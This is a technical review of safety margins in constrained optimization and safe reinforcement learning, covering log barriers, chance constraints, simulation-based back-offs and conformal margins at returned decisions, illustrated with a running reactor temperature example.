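*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) uses this pairing to show that a barrier solution satisfies the usual optimality conditions, except that slack times multiplier equals η instead of zero. In a convex problem, explicit margins of η/λᵢ would produce exactly the same solution. Here λᵢ is the multiplier at the barrier solution, which is close to the original problem's multiplier when η is small. In the reactor, λ is 2 kg per kelvin, so a weight of η = 10 kg leaves a margin of 5 K.

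With several constraints, the formula gives the least slack to those the optimizer pushes against hardest, regardless of their model error. If η = 0.1, a constraint with a multiplier of 10 gets a slack of 0.01, while one with a multiplier of 0.5 gets 0.2. If the model of each constraint can be wrong by 0.05, the first constraint could be violated, while the second has four times the slack it needs.

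Raising η to 0.5 protects both constraints, but it gives the second a slack of 1, twenty times the possible error. Because λᵢ × slackᵢ = η, the barrier reduces performance by about the same amount for every active constraint, here 0.5 each or 1 in total. Explicit margins of 0.05 would reduce it by about 0.5 for the first constraint and 0.025 for the second. An engineer can get the same result with the barrier by giving each constraint its own weight, ηᵢ = λᵢmᵢ, but must know the multipliers to do so.

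The slack also depends on factors unrelated to safety, such as price. Suppose the optimizer maximizes revenue, and each kilogram sells for €1. With η = €10, the set point is 415 K, and under the residual assumed earlier, (x − 400)/5, the hottest spot is at 418 K. If the price doubles, λ rises to €4 per kelvin, the slack shrinks to 2.5 K, and the set point moves to 417.5 K. The hottest spot is now at 421 K, which violates the limit even though the reactor and its model haven't changed.

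The barrier does provide slack in the earlier case where output peaks at exactly 420 K and the original multiplier is zero. Suppose output falls by 0.1 kg times the square of the distance from the peak in kelvin. A barrier with η = 10 kg then leaves about 7 K of slack and reduces output by 5 kg.

### The bound on lost performance

In a convex problem, the barrier worsens the objective by at most

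number of constraints × η.

With the multipliers fixed at λᵢ = η/slackᵢ, the sum f + Σλᵢĝᵢ is convex and its gradient is zero at the barrier solution, so the barrier solution minimizes it. Each λᵢĝᵢ equals −η there, so the minimum is the barrier solution's loss minus η per constraint. At the best permitted decision, every ĝᵢ is zero or negative, so the sum is at most f. The barrier solution's loss therefore exceeds the best permitted loss by at most η per constraint.

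For the reactor, the bound and the actual loss are both 10 kg. In larger problems the bound can be loose, because it counts constraints that the optimizer never comes near. The bound also relies on the optimizer finding the exact minimum of the penalized loss.

### Why standard solvers remove the margin

Interior-point solvers, a standard tool for convex problems, use barriers to find the true optimum, so any remaining slack is an error in their results. They start with a large η, minimize, reduce η, and repeat from the last solution. Starting with a tiny η would be harder because, as Zeng and Zhang explain, the penalty is then negligible over most of the permitted set and rises steeply in a thin layer at its edge.

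If a solver reduces the barrier weight η from 10 kg to 10⁻⁸ kg in the reactor problem, the set point it returns is 5 × 10⁻⁹ K below the limit. Every intermediate set point was also below the limit, but the returned one has no useful margin.

- **Stop early.** The engineer solves the problem once without a margin, reads off λ, and ends a second run at η = λm. This works for one constraint, but with several it gives the uneven slacks described above.
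- **Add an explicit margin.** The engineer changes the penalty to −η log(−ĝ(x) − m) and lets the solver shrink η as usual. The final slack is then m, whatever the multiplier.

An explicit margin is usually the better choice because its size can vary with the model error. Stopping early makes more sense when reducing η takes a lot of time or resources, as it does when every evaluation is an experiment.

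### Learning safely with noisy measurements

When trials run on a real plant rather than inside a computer, every decision tried on the way to the optimum has to be safe, as well as the optimum itself. Usmanova and colleagues designed LB-SGD for this case. It minimizes the barrier function by stochastic gradient descent, which takes repeated steps downhill using noisy estimates of the slope.

LB-SGD uses measurements of the loss and the constraints, without a formula for either. In the reactor, it would set a temperature, then measure the yield and the hottest spot. Because it measures the true constraint g, it doesn't need the assumption that the tank is perfectly mixed. It requires a starting point with known slack, bounds on the measurement noise, and a bound M on each constraint's curvature. Near the boundary, some direction must also lead away from all the nearby limits at once.

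At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It measures the loss, the constraints and their slopes several times and averages the results. If it can measure only values, it estimates the slopes from trials at nearby points, close enough to be safe themselves.
2. It subtracts an allowance for noise from each measured slack.
3. It computes the gradient of the penalized loss. Because the gradient contains η/slack, an error in the measured slack matters more near the limit, roughly in proportion to 1/slack². More measurements are therefore necessary there.
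4. It moves downhill by a distance of at most slack/(2θ + √(slack × M)) for each constraint, where θ is an upper estimate of how steeply the constraint changes in the direction of the step.

The distance rule ensures that one step uses up at most half of any slack. Suppose the set point is 410 K. With the residual above, the hottest spot is at 412 K, so the true slack is 8 K. The hottest spot warms by 1.2 K for each kelvin of set point, and the constraint has no curvature, so the rule allows a step of 8/2.4 = 3⅓ K. That step would bring the hottest spot to 416 K and leave 4 K of slack. A second cap, which prevents the barrier's gradient from changing too much within a step, reduces the step to about 1.4 K for η = 5 kg. The process settles with the hottest spot at 417 K.

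The algorithm guarantees, with a chosen probability, that all trials are safe. For a probability of 95% over 100 steps with one constraint, each noise allowance may fail with a probability of 0.0005. If one temperature reading has a noise level of 0.5 K and the algorithm averages 25 readings, the allowance is about 0.28 K. Running 10,000 steps instead of 100 raises it only to 0.35 K, so a long run needs little extra caution.

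Usmanova and colleagues also prove that the slack never falls below a fixed fraction of η. They need this result to show that the steps do not become vanishingly small, but the bound is too weak to serve as a margin. Even in the best case, the fraction is about 0.04 for one constraint and 3 × 10⁻⁹ for five.

Safety slows learning. In a convex problem, the number of measurements grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the accepted shortfall in performance, compared with 1/ε³ for good methods that know the constraints in advance. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of measurements by 64 instead of 8. These are worst-case rates, and Usmanova and colleagues used only a few measurements per step in their small test problems.

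Keeping away from the boundary can also help the search. LB-SGD was compared with LineBO, which repeatedly picks a direction and searches for the best safe point along it. LineBO worked well when the optimum was in the interior but tended to get stuck when it was on the boundary, because few directions near a limit are both safe and useful.

### The same method for policies

Usmanova and colleagues then trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using a policy with about 588,400 parameters. To get a safe start, they first trained each robot on an easier task with a larger goal area. When they switched to the harder task, LB-SGD kept costs within the limit for all three robots. A method that adjusts a multiplier on cost had to relearn the multiplier, and its costs rose rapidly. LB-SGD's policies earned slightly less reward. The result is encouraging but does not test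 the theorem, because the theorem assumes unbiased measurements and the cost estimates came from a learned model and could be biased.

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) adapts the theory to CMDPs. Its algorithm runs the current policy for a number of episodes, each cut off after a fixed number of steps, and averages the results to estimate the reward, the cost and their gradients. It doesn't need a simulator that can start from any state. With high probability, every policy it runs satisfies the limits. Under some conditions on the type of policy, the final policy is also close to the best possible, whereas the general theorem for nonconvex problems guarantees only a point where the gradient is nearly zero.

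The number of samples the barrier method needs again grows as 1/ε⁶. An earlier algorithm, C-NPG-PDA, needs about 1/ε⁴ samples, but guarantees only that violations average out to zero over the run. For ε = 0.1, the barrier method's stronger guarantee takes about 100 times as many samples, ignoring constants. OptPess-LP gives a similar guarantee on expected cost for problems with a small, finite set of states, while the barrier method also works with neural networks.

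### Interior-point policy optimization

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), a method from 2020, adds the barrier to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It maximizes the usual reward objective plus

(1/t) log(d − expected cost),

so 1/t plays the role of η. IPO is simple to implement, but its formula has no counterpart to LB-SGD's noise allowance or its rule for the length of a step. It also requires a policy that already satisfies the limit, since the logarithm does not exist beyond it.

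Belouadah and colleagues compared IPO with their own method, CSPO, and ten others on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. CSPO adjusts a multiplier on cost and adds a penalty only after a violation. EPO, one of the ten others, also penalizes only violations and learns the shape of its penalty. The table gives averages over the last 100 rounds of training.

| Task | IPO cost | CSPO cost | EPO cost | IPO reward | CSPO reward |
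|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 26.6 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 3,124 | 3,232 |
| Humanoid | 30.4 | 18.0 | 13.1 | 6,270 | 6,497 |
| HalfCheetah | 23.8 | 15.5 | 10.9 | 1,826 | 2,008 |
| Hopper | 27.1 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 186 | 1,692 |
| Swimmer | 25.6 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 45 | 91 |
| CarButton | 34.7 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 1.13 | 0.70 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 27.41 | 27.11 |
| PointButton | 28.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 7.92 | 10.15 |
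| PointGoal | 27.5 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.35 | 23.79 |

IPO exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, and on six of them by more than the reported uncertainty. CSPO stayed below it on all nine, and EPO on eight. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the formulas, because the exact minimizer of a barrier has slack and that of an exterior penalty does not. But none of these methods finds an exact minimizer. They train neural networks on noisy estimates of cost, starting from policies that may already violate the limit. Training evidently did not preserve IPO's slack of η/λ, and the slack that CSPO and EPO left was not deliberately chosen.

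Belouadah and colleagues ran each method only five times. They list one penalty setting for IPO but two for CSPO, one for the walking and swimming robots and another for the navigation tasks. Better tuning might improve IPO's results. Even so, a barrier in the training objective may not keep a learned policy inside the limit.

### Choosing among the three forms

All three forms of margin can apply to the reactor, but they protect against different things.

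| Form | In the reactor | What the engineer needs to know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken set | Set points up to 415 K | A bound on the model error at the remaining decisions | No violation, if the bound holds |
| Lowered cost limit | Training to overheat at most 3% of batches when the limit is 5% | A bound on the error in the estimated expected cost | An average within the limit, if the bound holds |
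| Barrier penalty | A weight of 10 kg, which leaves 5 K | The multiplier | In a convex problem, a loss of at most η per constraint |
| Barrier penalty with LB-SGD's rules | Trials that approach the limit step by step | A safe start and bounds on noise and curvature | Safety of every trial, with a chosen probability |

The shrunken set is the natural choice for a runaway reaction, because even one overheated batch may be unacceptable and the margin relates directly to the error in kelvin. A lowered cost limit suits requirements on an average, such as the share of batches discarded for being slightly too warm.

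A barrier is most useful when the search runs on the real system and nobody has a good model of the limit. When a model and an error bound exist, a barrier alone is an indirect way to set a margin, because the slack it leaves changes with prices and multipliers.

A barrier penalty can also be combined with a tightened constraint. Suppose LB-SGD tunes the reactor with a thermometer that may read up to 1 K too low. Averaging removes random noise but not a constant offset, so no number of readings would reveal the error. The engineer can allow for it by using 419 K instead of 420 K as the limit inside the logarithm.

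## Choosing a margin for a target probability of violation

The thermometer could be wrong by at most 1 K, so a margin of 1 K covered its error. Many errors have no such bound, or one so large that covering it would cost too much. If the engineer knows how the error varies, a smaller margin can keep the probability of a violation at or below a target, p. This requirement is a chance constraint:

P(g(x) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − p.

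How small p should be depends on how much harm a violation does and how much the margin worsens the objective. A chance constraint limits only how often violations happen, so a batch that overheats by 0.1 K counts the same as one that overheats by 20 K.

### From a probability to a number of standard deviations

Suppose the engineer has corrected the reactor's model for poor mixing. The residual now averages zero but still varies from batch to batch, with a standard deviation, σ, of 2 K. The optimizer returns a set point with a model slack of m, so a batch violates the limit if its residual exceeds m. The margin must therefore be the value that the residual exceeds with the target probability, p.

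The margin is m = kσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. If the error is normally distributed, k is 1.645 for a target of 5% and 2.33 for 1%. The reactor then needs a margin of 3.3 K or 4.7 K, which reduces output by about 6.6 or 9.3 kg a batch. If the error has a nonzero mean μ, the margin is μ + kσ.

These values of k depend on the shape of the normal distribution's tail. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality gives a margin that works for every shape:

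P(r − μ ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

When μ = 0 and t > 0, the probability that r ≥ m is at most the average of (r + t)² divided by (m + t)², which is (σ² + t²)/(m + t)². Choosing t = σ²/m minimizes this and proves the bound, σ²/(σ² + m²). Setting the bound equal to p with m = kσ gives k = √((1 − p)/p).

| Target | k, normal error | Margin | k, Cantelli | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 3.3 K | 4.36 | 8.7 K |
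| 1% | 2.33 | 4.7 K | 9.95 | 19.9 K |

The extra 5.4 K at the 5% target protects against unusual distributions. Suppose the hottest spot is just over 3.3 K hotter than predicted in 27% of batches, perhaps those made with one supplier's feed, and 1.2 K cooler than predicted in the rest. The error still has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 K, but a margin of 3.3 K is too small in 27% of batches.

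An engineer can rule out that case if a plot of a few hundred residuals shows a single peak. For single-peaked distributions, a sharper inequality lowers the two values of k to 2.81 and 6.59. The assumption about the tail matters more as the target probability shrinks. For a target of one in a million, k is 4.75 if the error is normal and 1,000 under Cantelli's inequality.

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) describes Cantelli margins as well known for keeping a process too far from its limits, and multiplies each one by a tuned factor between 0 and 1. At a 5% target, a factor of 0.38 gives the same margin as assuming a normally distributed error. Any factor below 1 gives up the guarantee of Cantelli's inequality, so the engineer has to find the violation rate by testing.

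### Many random coefficients

The same idea applies to the linear limit a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c when its coefficients vary randomly. Let each aⱼ vary independently around āⱼ with a standard deviation of sⱼ. The variances of independent terms add up, so a margin of k standard deviations gives

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + k√(s₁²x₁² + … + sₙ²xₙ²) ≤ c.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that this is also a worst-case constraint. It holds exactly when the original limit holds for all coefficients in the ellipsoid

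((a₁ − ā₁)/s₁)² + … + ((aₙ − āₙ)/sₙ)² ≤ k².

The interval version allows every coefficient to take its worst value at once, but the ellipsoid excludes those extreme combinations. With 100 equal terms, the interval margin is 100 times the largest error in one term, while the ellipsoidal margin is 10k times the standard deviation of one term. Constraint 372 of PILOT4 had a standard deviation of about 35, so a 5% target needs a margin of about 58 instead of the interval margin of 104.9. The reduction is modest because one term contributes most of the uncertainty.

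With normally distributed coefficients, k = 1.645 is enough to meet a 5% target because only errors that raise the left-hand side can violate the constraint. The ellipsoid does not have to contain 95% of the possible coefficients, which would require k ≈ 7.5 for 40 coefficients.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compared the two versions on an antenna made of 40 rings, each with an adjustable weight. The antenna had to respond almost evenly to signals from a narrow range of directions and as little as possible to signals from most others. Without a margin, the unwanted response was 0.018 with exact weights, but it was at least 97 in each of 100 sampled antennas whose weights were off by up to 0.1%. With a margin for 0.1% errors, the unwanted response was about 0.110 in the interval version and 0.065 in the ellipsoidal one.

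Both designs also worked with errors of up to 2%. The ellipsoidal design kept the unwanted response below 0.072 and missed the required evenness by at most 0.009, while the interval design met the evenness requirement in every case. But samples of 100 are too small to measure rare failures well. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski advise using the ellipsoidal version only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and their distribution has a known, light tail.

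### Limits that must hold at every step

If a controller has a 5% chance of breaking a limit at each of 100 steps, and the errors are independent, it breaks the limit at least once in

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

of runs. A joint chance constraint instead requires all the limits to hold at all steps with probability 1 − p. The simplest way to meet it uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. The engineer can therefore divide the 5% into 100 shares of 0.05%. For a normal error this raises k from 1.645 to 3.29, so the margin doubles. Under Cantelli's inequality k rises from 4.36 to 44.7. The shares need not be equal, and it pays to give larger ones to the limits with the largest multipliers, where each unit of margin costs most.

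With independent errors, the union bound gives a margin barely larger than necessary. But suppose the reactor's residual depends on the feed and stays the same for a whole batch. If the set point is also constant, a batch violates the limit at every step or at none, so a margin of 1.645σ, or 3.3 K, is enough to keep the overall violation rate at the 5% target. The union bound would require 6.6 K, and the engineer would lose another 6.6 kg a batch to reduce the rate to 0.05%. If the error changed every ten steps, a batch would have about ten independent chances to fail, and k = 2.57 would be enough.

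Under a joint constraint, a run counts as a failure once it breaks any limit, so avoiding further violations no longer helps satisfy the constraint. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), simulated trajectories that hit an obstacle then followed the lowest-cost path, as the theory predicts. If a second violation would do more damage, the engineer has to limit it separately.

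### Finding the back-off by simulation

Few real plants have a simple formula for σ, because a controller is correcting errors all the time. Process engineers therefore often calculate back-offs by simulating the closed loop, that is, the plant with its controller running:

1. Optimize the operating point or policy without a back-off.
2. Simulate it many times, drawing the disturbances and uncertain parameters at random.
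3. For each constraint and each step, find the value that the constraint function exceeds in a share p of the runs, and subtract its mean. The difference is the back-off.
4. Tighten the constraints by these amounts, optimize again and return to step 2, until the back-offs stop changing.

The repetition is necessary because the process's variability may change at the new operating point. For a joint constraint, the engineer can scale the back-offs until the share of runs that break at least one limit is p. This share already accounts for correlation, so the union bound is unnecessary.

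The simulations can run before operation begins. *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2021) computes the back-offs this way, and the controller then uses them as fixed numbers. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (2019) ran the cycle 16 times.

### Why better feedback shrinks the back-off

According to Soliman and colleagues, the best back-off depends on the plant's dynamics, the disturbances and the control system. The feed tank shows the effect of the control system. Suppose random flows change its level by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 m at each step, and the pump corrects a fraction K of the error. The level's standard deviation settles at

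0.05/√(1 − (1 − K)²).

This standard deviation is 0.115 m for K = 0.1 and 0.058 m for K = 0.5, so the stronger correction cuts the back-off for a 5% probability of violation from 0.19 m to 0.095 m. Without feedback, the standard deviation keeps growing, as the tube did.

In *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad expressed this effect in dollars. They chose the operating point and the controller together for a model of an evaporator, which boils solvent off a liquid to concentrate it. The product's concentration must be at least 35%, and the multiplier of this limit is about $229 an hour per percentage point. The back-offs below are for 95% confidence, which Nabil and colleagues treat as two standard deviations.

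| Operation | Concentration | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit, no disturbances | 35.00% | $693.41 |
| Backed off, with feedback | 35.26% | $634.76 |
| Backed off, without feedback | 39.75% | −$414.92 |

Feedback makes the back-off 18 times smaller and turns a loss into a profit. For the smaller back-off, the multiplier predicts a cost of 0.26 × 229 ≈ $60 an hour, close to the actual $58.65.

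Limits on the controller's inputs restrict how much feedback can reduce variation. The evaporator's controller varies the flow of recirculating liquid. Its gain implies that a swing of two standard deviations takes this flow from 27.8 kg/min to about zero, its lower limit. In a simpler example, Nabil and colleagues held a mass on a spring as close as possible to a limit at 1 m. Raising the maximum force from 15 to 18 N cut the back-off from 0.36 to 0.17 m. Both examples assume a linear model, normally distributed disturbances and a controller that knows the state exactly, so a real plant would probably need larger back-offs.

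### Back-offs for learned controllers

Pan and colleagues used a back-off derived from simulated runs as the margin for their learned reactor controller. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, used the full cycle to train a neural network that controls a simulated bioreactor. The network sets the light and nitrate feed for cyanobacteria that produce a natural colouring, and it has to keep the nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass each below a limit at every step.

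They first trained the network without back-offs and set the initial back-offs from the quantiles of its simulated runs. They then used a search algorithm to scale the back-offs, retraining the network from its previous version after each change. The search took at most 13 rounds. To allow for chance, they compared the target with a lower confidence bound on the share of successful runs instead of the share itself. For example, if 1,000 runs produce no violations, we can be 99% confident that at least 99.5% of runs would succeed.

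| Case | Target | Runs within all limits, without and with back-offs | Final product concentration, without and with back-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations, uncertain parameters | 99% | 51%, 100% | 0.167, 0.163 |
| Model learned from 8 batches | 95% | 24%, 97% | 0.171, 0.153 |

The back-offs reduced output by about 2% in the first case and 11% in the second. The networks without back-offs had produced some of that output only by breaking the limits.

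*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues, 2026) builds the back-off into training. The policy adjusts a precomputed spacecraft trajectory and sets the strength of the feedback at each step. Training penalizes the policy if the 95% quantile of a constraint function, over many simulated flights, is above zero. This quantile is the mean plus the back-off, so the policy can lower the penalty by moving away from the limit or by reducing the spread. Chaudhary and colleagues report fuel use competitive with an established method on a simulated flight from Earth to Mars. But the 5% allowance applies to each engine impulse separately, so the chance that at least one impulse exceeds its limit may be higher than 5%.

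A learned controller can also add its own error. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to imitate a slower predictive controller. They first set the largest acceptable imitation error and tighten the predictive controller's limits to cover it. They then alternate between training and testing until the network's error stays within that bound with the required probability.

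### Few samples and biased models

A back-off estimated from 100 simulated runs for a 1% target depends on the one or two worst runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a violation. For a union-bound share of 0.05%, it takes 5,990. Estimating σ instead requires less data but relies on the assumed shape of the tail, and the estimate may be too low. If the engineer estimates the mean and σ from 10 normally distributed residuals, k has to be 2.91 to meet a 5% target with 95% confidence, compared with 1.645 if both were known exactly. With 100 residuals, 1.93 is enough.

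Trying many back-offs and keeping the best also raises the chance that one passes by luck. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* allows for this in a study of a simulated reactor with 54 candidate controllers. Its formula requires 1,156 runs to show, with near certainty, that at most 3% of future runs will be worse than the fifth-worst run in the test. A single candidate would need 977, so allowing for all 54 raises the requirement by only about 18%. The chosen back-offs raised the share of runs without violations from 96.9% to 99.5%, and from 96.3% to 99.6% in 1,000 fresh runs. However, the controller sometimes stopped short of the requested output, because reaching it would have broken the tightened limits.

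As with the perturbation test, more runs do not help if the model is wrong in the same way in all of them. Suppose the engineer goes back to the perfectly mixed reactor model and varies only the set point, with a standard deviation of 0.5 K. The back-off for a 1% target is 1.2 K, and 1% of simulated batches violate the limit. The optimizer returns a set point of 418.8 K, at which the hottest spot in the real reactor averages 422.6 K, so nearly every real batch violates the limit. Increasing the back-off to three standard deviations would add only 0.3 K.

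Chaudhary and colleagues also acknowledge that their probabilities are only as credible as the simulator and the assumed uncertainty. The reactor's engineer got the σ in the formula μ + kσ from simulations, but these left out a μ of nearly 4 K, which can only be found by taking measurements on the plant near the returned set point.

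## Calibrating a margin on the decisions the optimizer returns

As the reactor example showed, a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong at the decision the optimizer returns. The risk usually grows with the number of candidates the optimizer compares.

### How a search finds the model's errors

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 designs for a pressure vessel, of which the 20 cheapest are unsafe and the rest are safe. The model passes every safe design. It also wrongly passes each unsafe one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, so it makes one mistake per 1,000 designs on average. The chance that it passes at least one unsafe design is

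1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Whenever that happens, the optimizer returns an unsafe design, because every unsafe design is cheaper than every safe one. A model that is correct for 99.9% of designs therefore leads to an unsafe choice in 64% of searches.

To reduce the 64% to 5%, the engineer would have to cut the chance of wrongly passing each design from 5% to 0.26%. If the errors are normally distributed and the unsafe designs are right at the limit, this takes a margin of 2.80 standard deviations instead of 1.645. With 1,000 such designs instead of 20, it takes 3.88. These figures assume independent errors. If a single flaw in the model affects all the unsafe designs equally, they pass or fail together, and a margin of 1.645 is enough to keep the chance at 5%. Most real searches are somewhere in between. An optimizer that adjusts continuous variables also has infinitely many candidates with correlated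 errors, so an engineer can rarely calculate the right number of standard deviations this way.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for estimates of value. When a decision-maker picks the alternative with the highest of several unbiased estimates, its real value is on average lower than its estimate. With three equally good alternatives and independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with 30 alternatives by about 2. The effect is smaller if the alternatives really differ, because the best one then has the highest estimate more often, but it does not disappear quickly. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), compared with 0.22 in the original article.

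Selection biases predicted slack in the same way. If ten reactor designs all reach exactly 420 K and the engineer picks the one with the lowest predicted temperature, a model error with a standard deviation of 2 K makes that prediction about 3.1 K too low on average.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the alternatives vary. For example, if the true values vary as much as the errors, the engineer moves each estimate halfway toward the average. With a correct prior, this removes the bias however many alternatives there are. For a safety limit, the engineer has to use a high quantile, because an unbiased estimate is not enough. The prior also has to be right for the extreme designs that the optimizer favours, for which data are often scarce.

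*HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing inductors for chips, describes searches that end outside the training data, near the best attainable performance. The learned model predicts held-out designs well, but full simulation shows that the returned design misses its target. In a synthetic problem from *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026), a single model of the whole range returned a decision far outside the true limit because its training data were unevenly spread. The paper's method used less data but repeatedly refitted a local model to the points nearest the current decision, and ended with almost no violation.

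### Split conformal margins

Split conformal prediction sizes a margin from held-out data without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. The engineer fits the model to one part of the data and sets aside N other points, drawn at random from the same source.
2. At each of these points, the engineer computes the residual.
3. The engineer sorts the residuals and uses the k-th smallest as the margin, where k is (1 − α)(N + 1) rounded up and α is the accepted share of misses.

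With 99 held-out points and α = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest residual. It covers a new random point with at least 90% probability. When the new point's residual is ranked with the 99 held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any model, however poor, as long as the new point comes from the same source as the held-out ones.

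In the reactor example, the 90% margin is too small for the set point the optimizer returns. With the residual assumed earlier, (x − 400)/5, and set points drawn evenly between 380 and 420 K, the margin is about 3.2 K. It covers every set point up to 416 K, which is 90% of the range. With this margin, the optimizer returns 416.8 K, where the residual is 3.36 K, so the hottest spot exceeds the limit by 0.16 K.

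*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) puts a conformal margin inside the optimization problem. The method, C-MICL, makes the margin proportional to a second model's estimate of the local error. Ovalle and colleagues prove that a decision permitted by the tightened constraint is truly safe with a probability of at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that, among truly safe decisions, those that pass the tightened constraint are as likely to be covered as those that do not. They acknowledge that the assumption could fail if the permitted decisions cluster where coverage is poor. In their tests on a simulated methane reactor, at least 90% of the returned decisions met the true constraint with every type of model they tried.

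### Why coverage says little about the returned decision

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang et al., 2026) proves that coverage of random points does not by itself limit how often returned decisions are unsafe. The evidence comes from one recent preprint, and other researchers still need to confirm its experiments, but anyone can check the central counterexample by hand.

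A decision consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint and the model constraint are

g = u + v − 1 ≤ 0 and ĝ = v − 1 ≤ 0.

The model leaves out u, so the residual equals u. If the held-out points are spread evenly over the square, a margin of 0.9 covers 90% of them. The tightened constraint is then v ≤ 0.1.

Every problem in the example rewards a high v, so the optimizer always returns v = 0.1. For problems that also reward a low u, it returns u = 0, where g = −0.9 and the decision is safe. The other problems reward a high u, so it returns u = 1, where g = 0.1 and the decision is unsafe. The violation rate is therefore the share of problems that reward a high u, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

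Raising the coverage to 99% changes the tightened constraint to v ≤ 0.01. The violations shrink from 0.1 to 0.01 but remain just as frequent. The same problems still end in violations if the model constraint is v − ½ ≤ 0, for which the residuals average zero, so the example does not depend on a model that is always too lenient.

#### Why reweighting the data does not help

If the optimizer tends to choose hot set points, one might give residuals from hot set points more weight when computing the quantile. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) develops such a method for cases where a model's predictions influence which points are evaluated next. Each weight is a likelihood ratio, the point's probability under the optimizer's choices divided by its probability in the held-out data.

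When the tightened constraint is active, the returned decision lies exactly on the line ĝ(x) + m = 0. A random point in the square has zero probability of falling on that line, so there are no held-out residuals on it to reweight, and the likelihood ratio does not exist. Thind and colleagues prove this for residuals with a continuous distribution. The ratio fails to exist even if the constraint is active in only some of the problems. In one of their studies, the constraint was active at 64% of the returned decisions for one system and 70% for another.

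Reweighting can work if the decision-maker acts at random with known probabilities. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy and data on its actions. They then move toward a better-performing policy but cap how much more likely any action may become, so the new policy can take only actions that the safe policy sometimes takes. An optimizer that returns one fixed point for each problem has no such overlap with the data. Prinster and colleagues, too, warn against picking the most aggressive policy that still looks safe, because this favours policies whose risk has been underestimated.

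### Tests on three simulated systems

Thind and colleagues compared violation rates with and without a 90% conformal margin on three benchmarks. They ran each benchmark five times with 200 problems per run. The methane reactor must produce a minimum flow of benzene, the Williams–Otto chemical plant must produce a minimum flow of product, and the Hanoi water network must maintain a minimum pressure at every junction. A simulator provides the true constraint for each benchmark.

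| System | Violations without the margin | Violations with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The same margins covered 89% to 94% of random points. In six of the 15 runs, adding the margin increased the number of violations by up to three. In two of those six, the margin was negative because the model's predictions already erred on the safe side at more than 90% of the held-out points.

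Two features of the experiment limit how far these figures generalize. Thind and colleagues had fitted the models to overestimate the true constraint at most training points, so much of the margin was already built in and the conformal step added little. They also drew their problems from five families, two of which were designed to steer the optimizer toward points where the model is comparatively lenient. Ordinary variation in prices would probably cause fewer violations.

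A second experiment avoided both features. It used 100 problems with randomly drawn prices on the methane reactor and the Williams–Otto plant, with two kinds of model, a neural network and a formula found by automated search. The margins covered about 90% or more of random points in all 30 runs, but less than 90% of the returned decisions in 26 of them. The lowest coverage of returned decisions, 17%, came from the methane reactor with a neural network and a C-MICL-type margin.

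To test whether the margins were too small everywhere near the limit, Thind and colleagues drew random points with about the same model slack as the returned decisions. In almost every run, coverage of these matched-boundary points was 12 to 70 percentage points higher than coverage of the returned decisions. The problem was therefore mostly where along the boundary the optimizer went. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimizer toward a fixed safe point, coverage of the returned decisions rose to 100% in 28 runs.

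These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ovalle and colleagues, who found at least 90% of decisions safe on the same reactor with the same type of margin. A decision the margin does not cover can still be safe if the constraint has slack. The two groups also used different solvers and trained their models separately. Neither difference obviously explains the gap, so an engineer should not assume that either result will carry over to a new system.

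#### The cost of a stricter quantile

An obvious response is to set the target coverage above 90%. Thind and colleagues tried this on the methane reactor with constant margins. The table shows the range over five runs.

| Target coverage | Returned decisions covered, formula | Returned decisions covered, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53–71% | 19–60% |
| 95% | 58–78% | 46–74% |
| 98% | 63–80% | 46–84% |
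| 99% | 100% | 76–96% |

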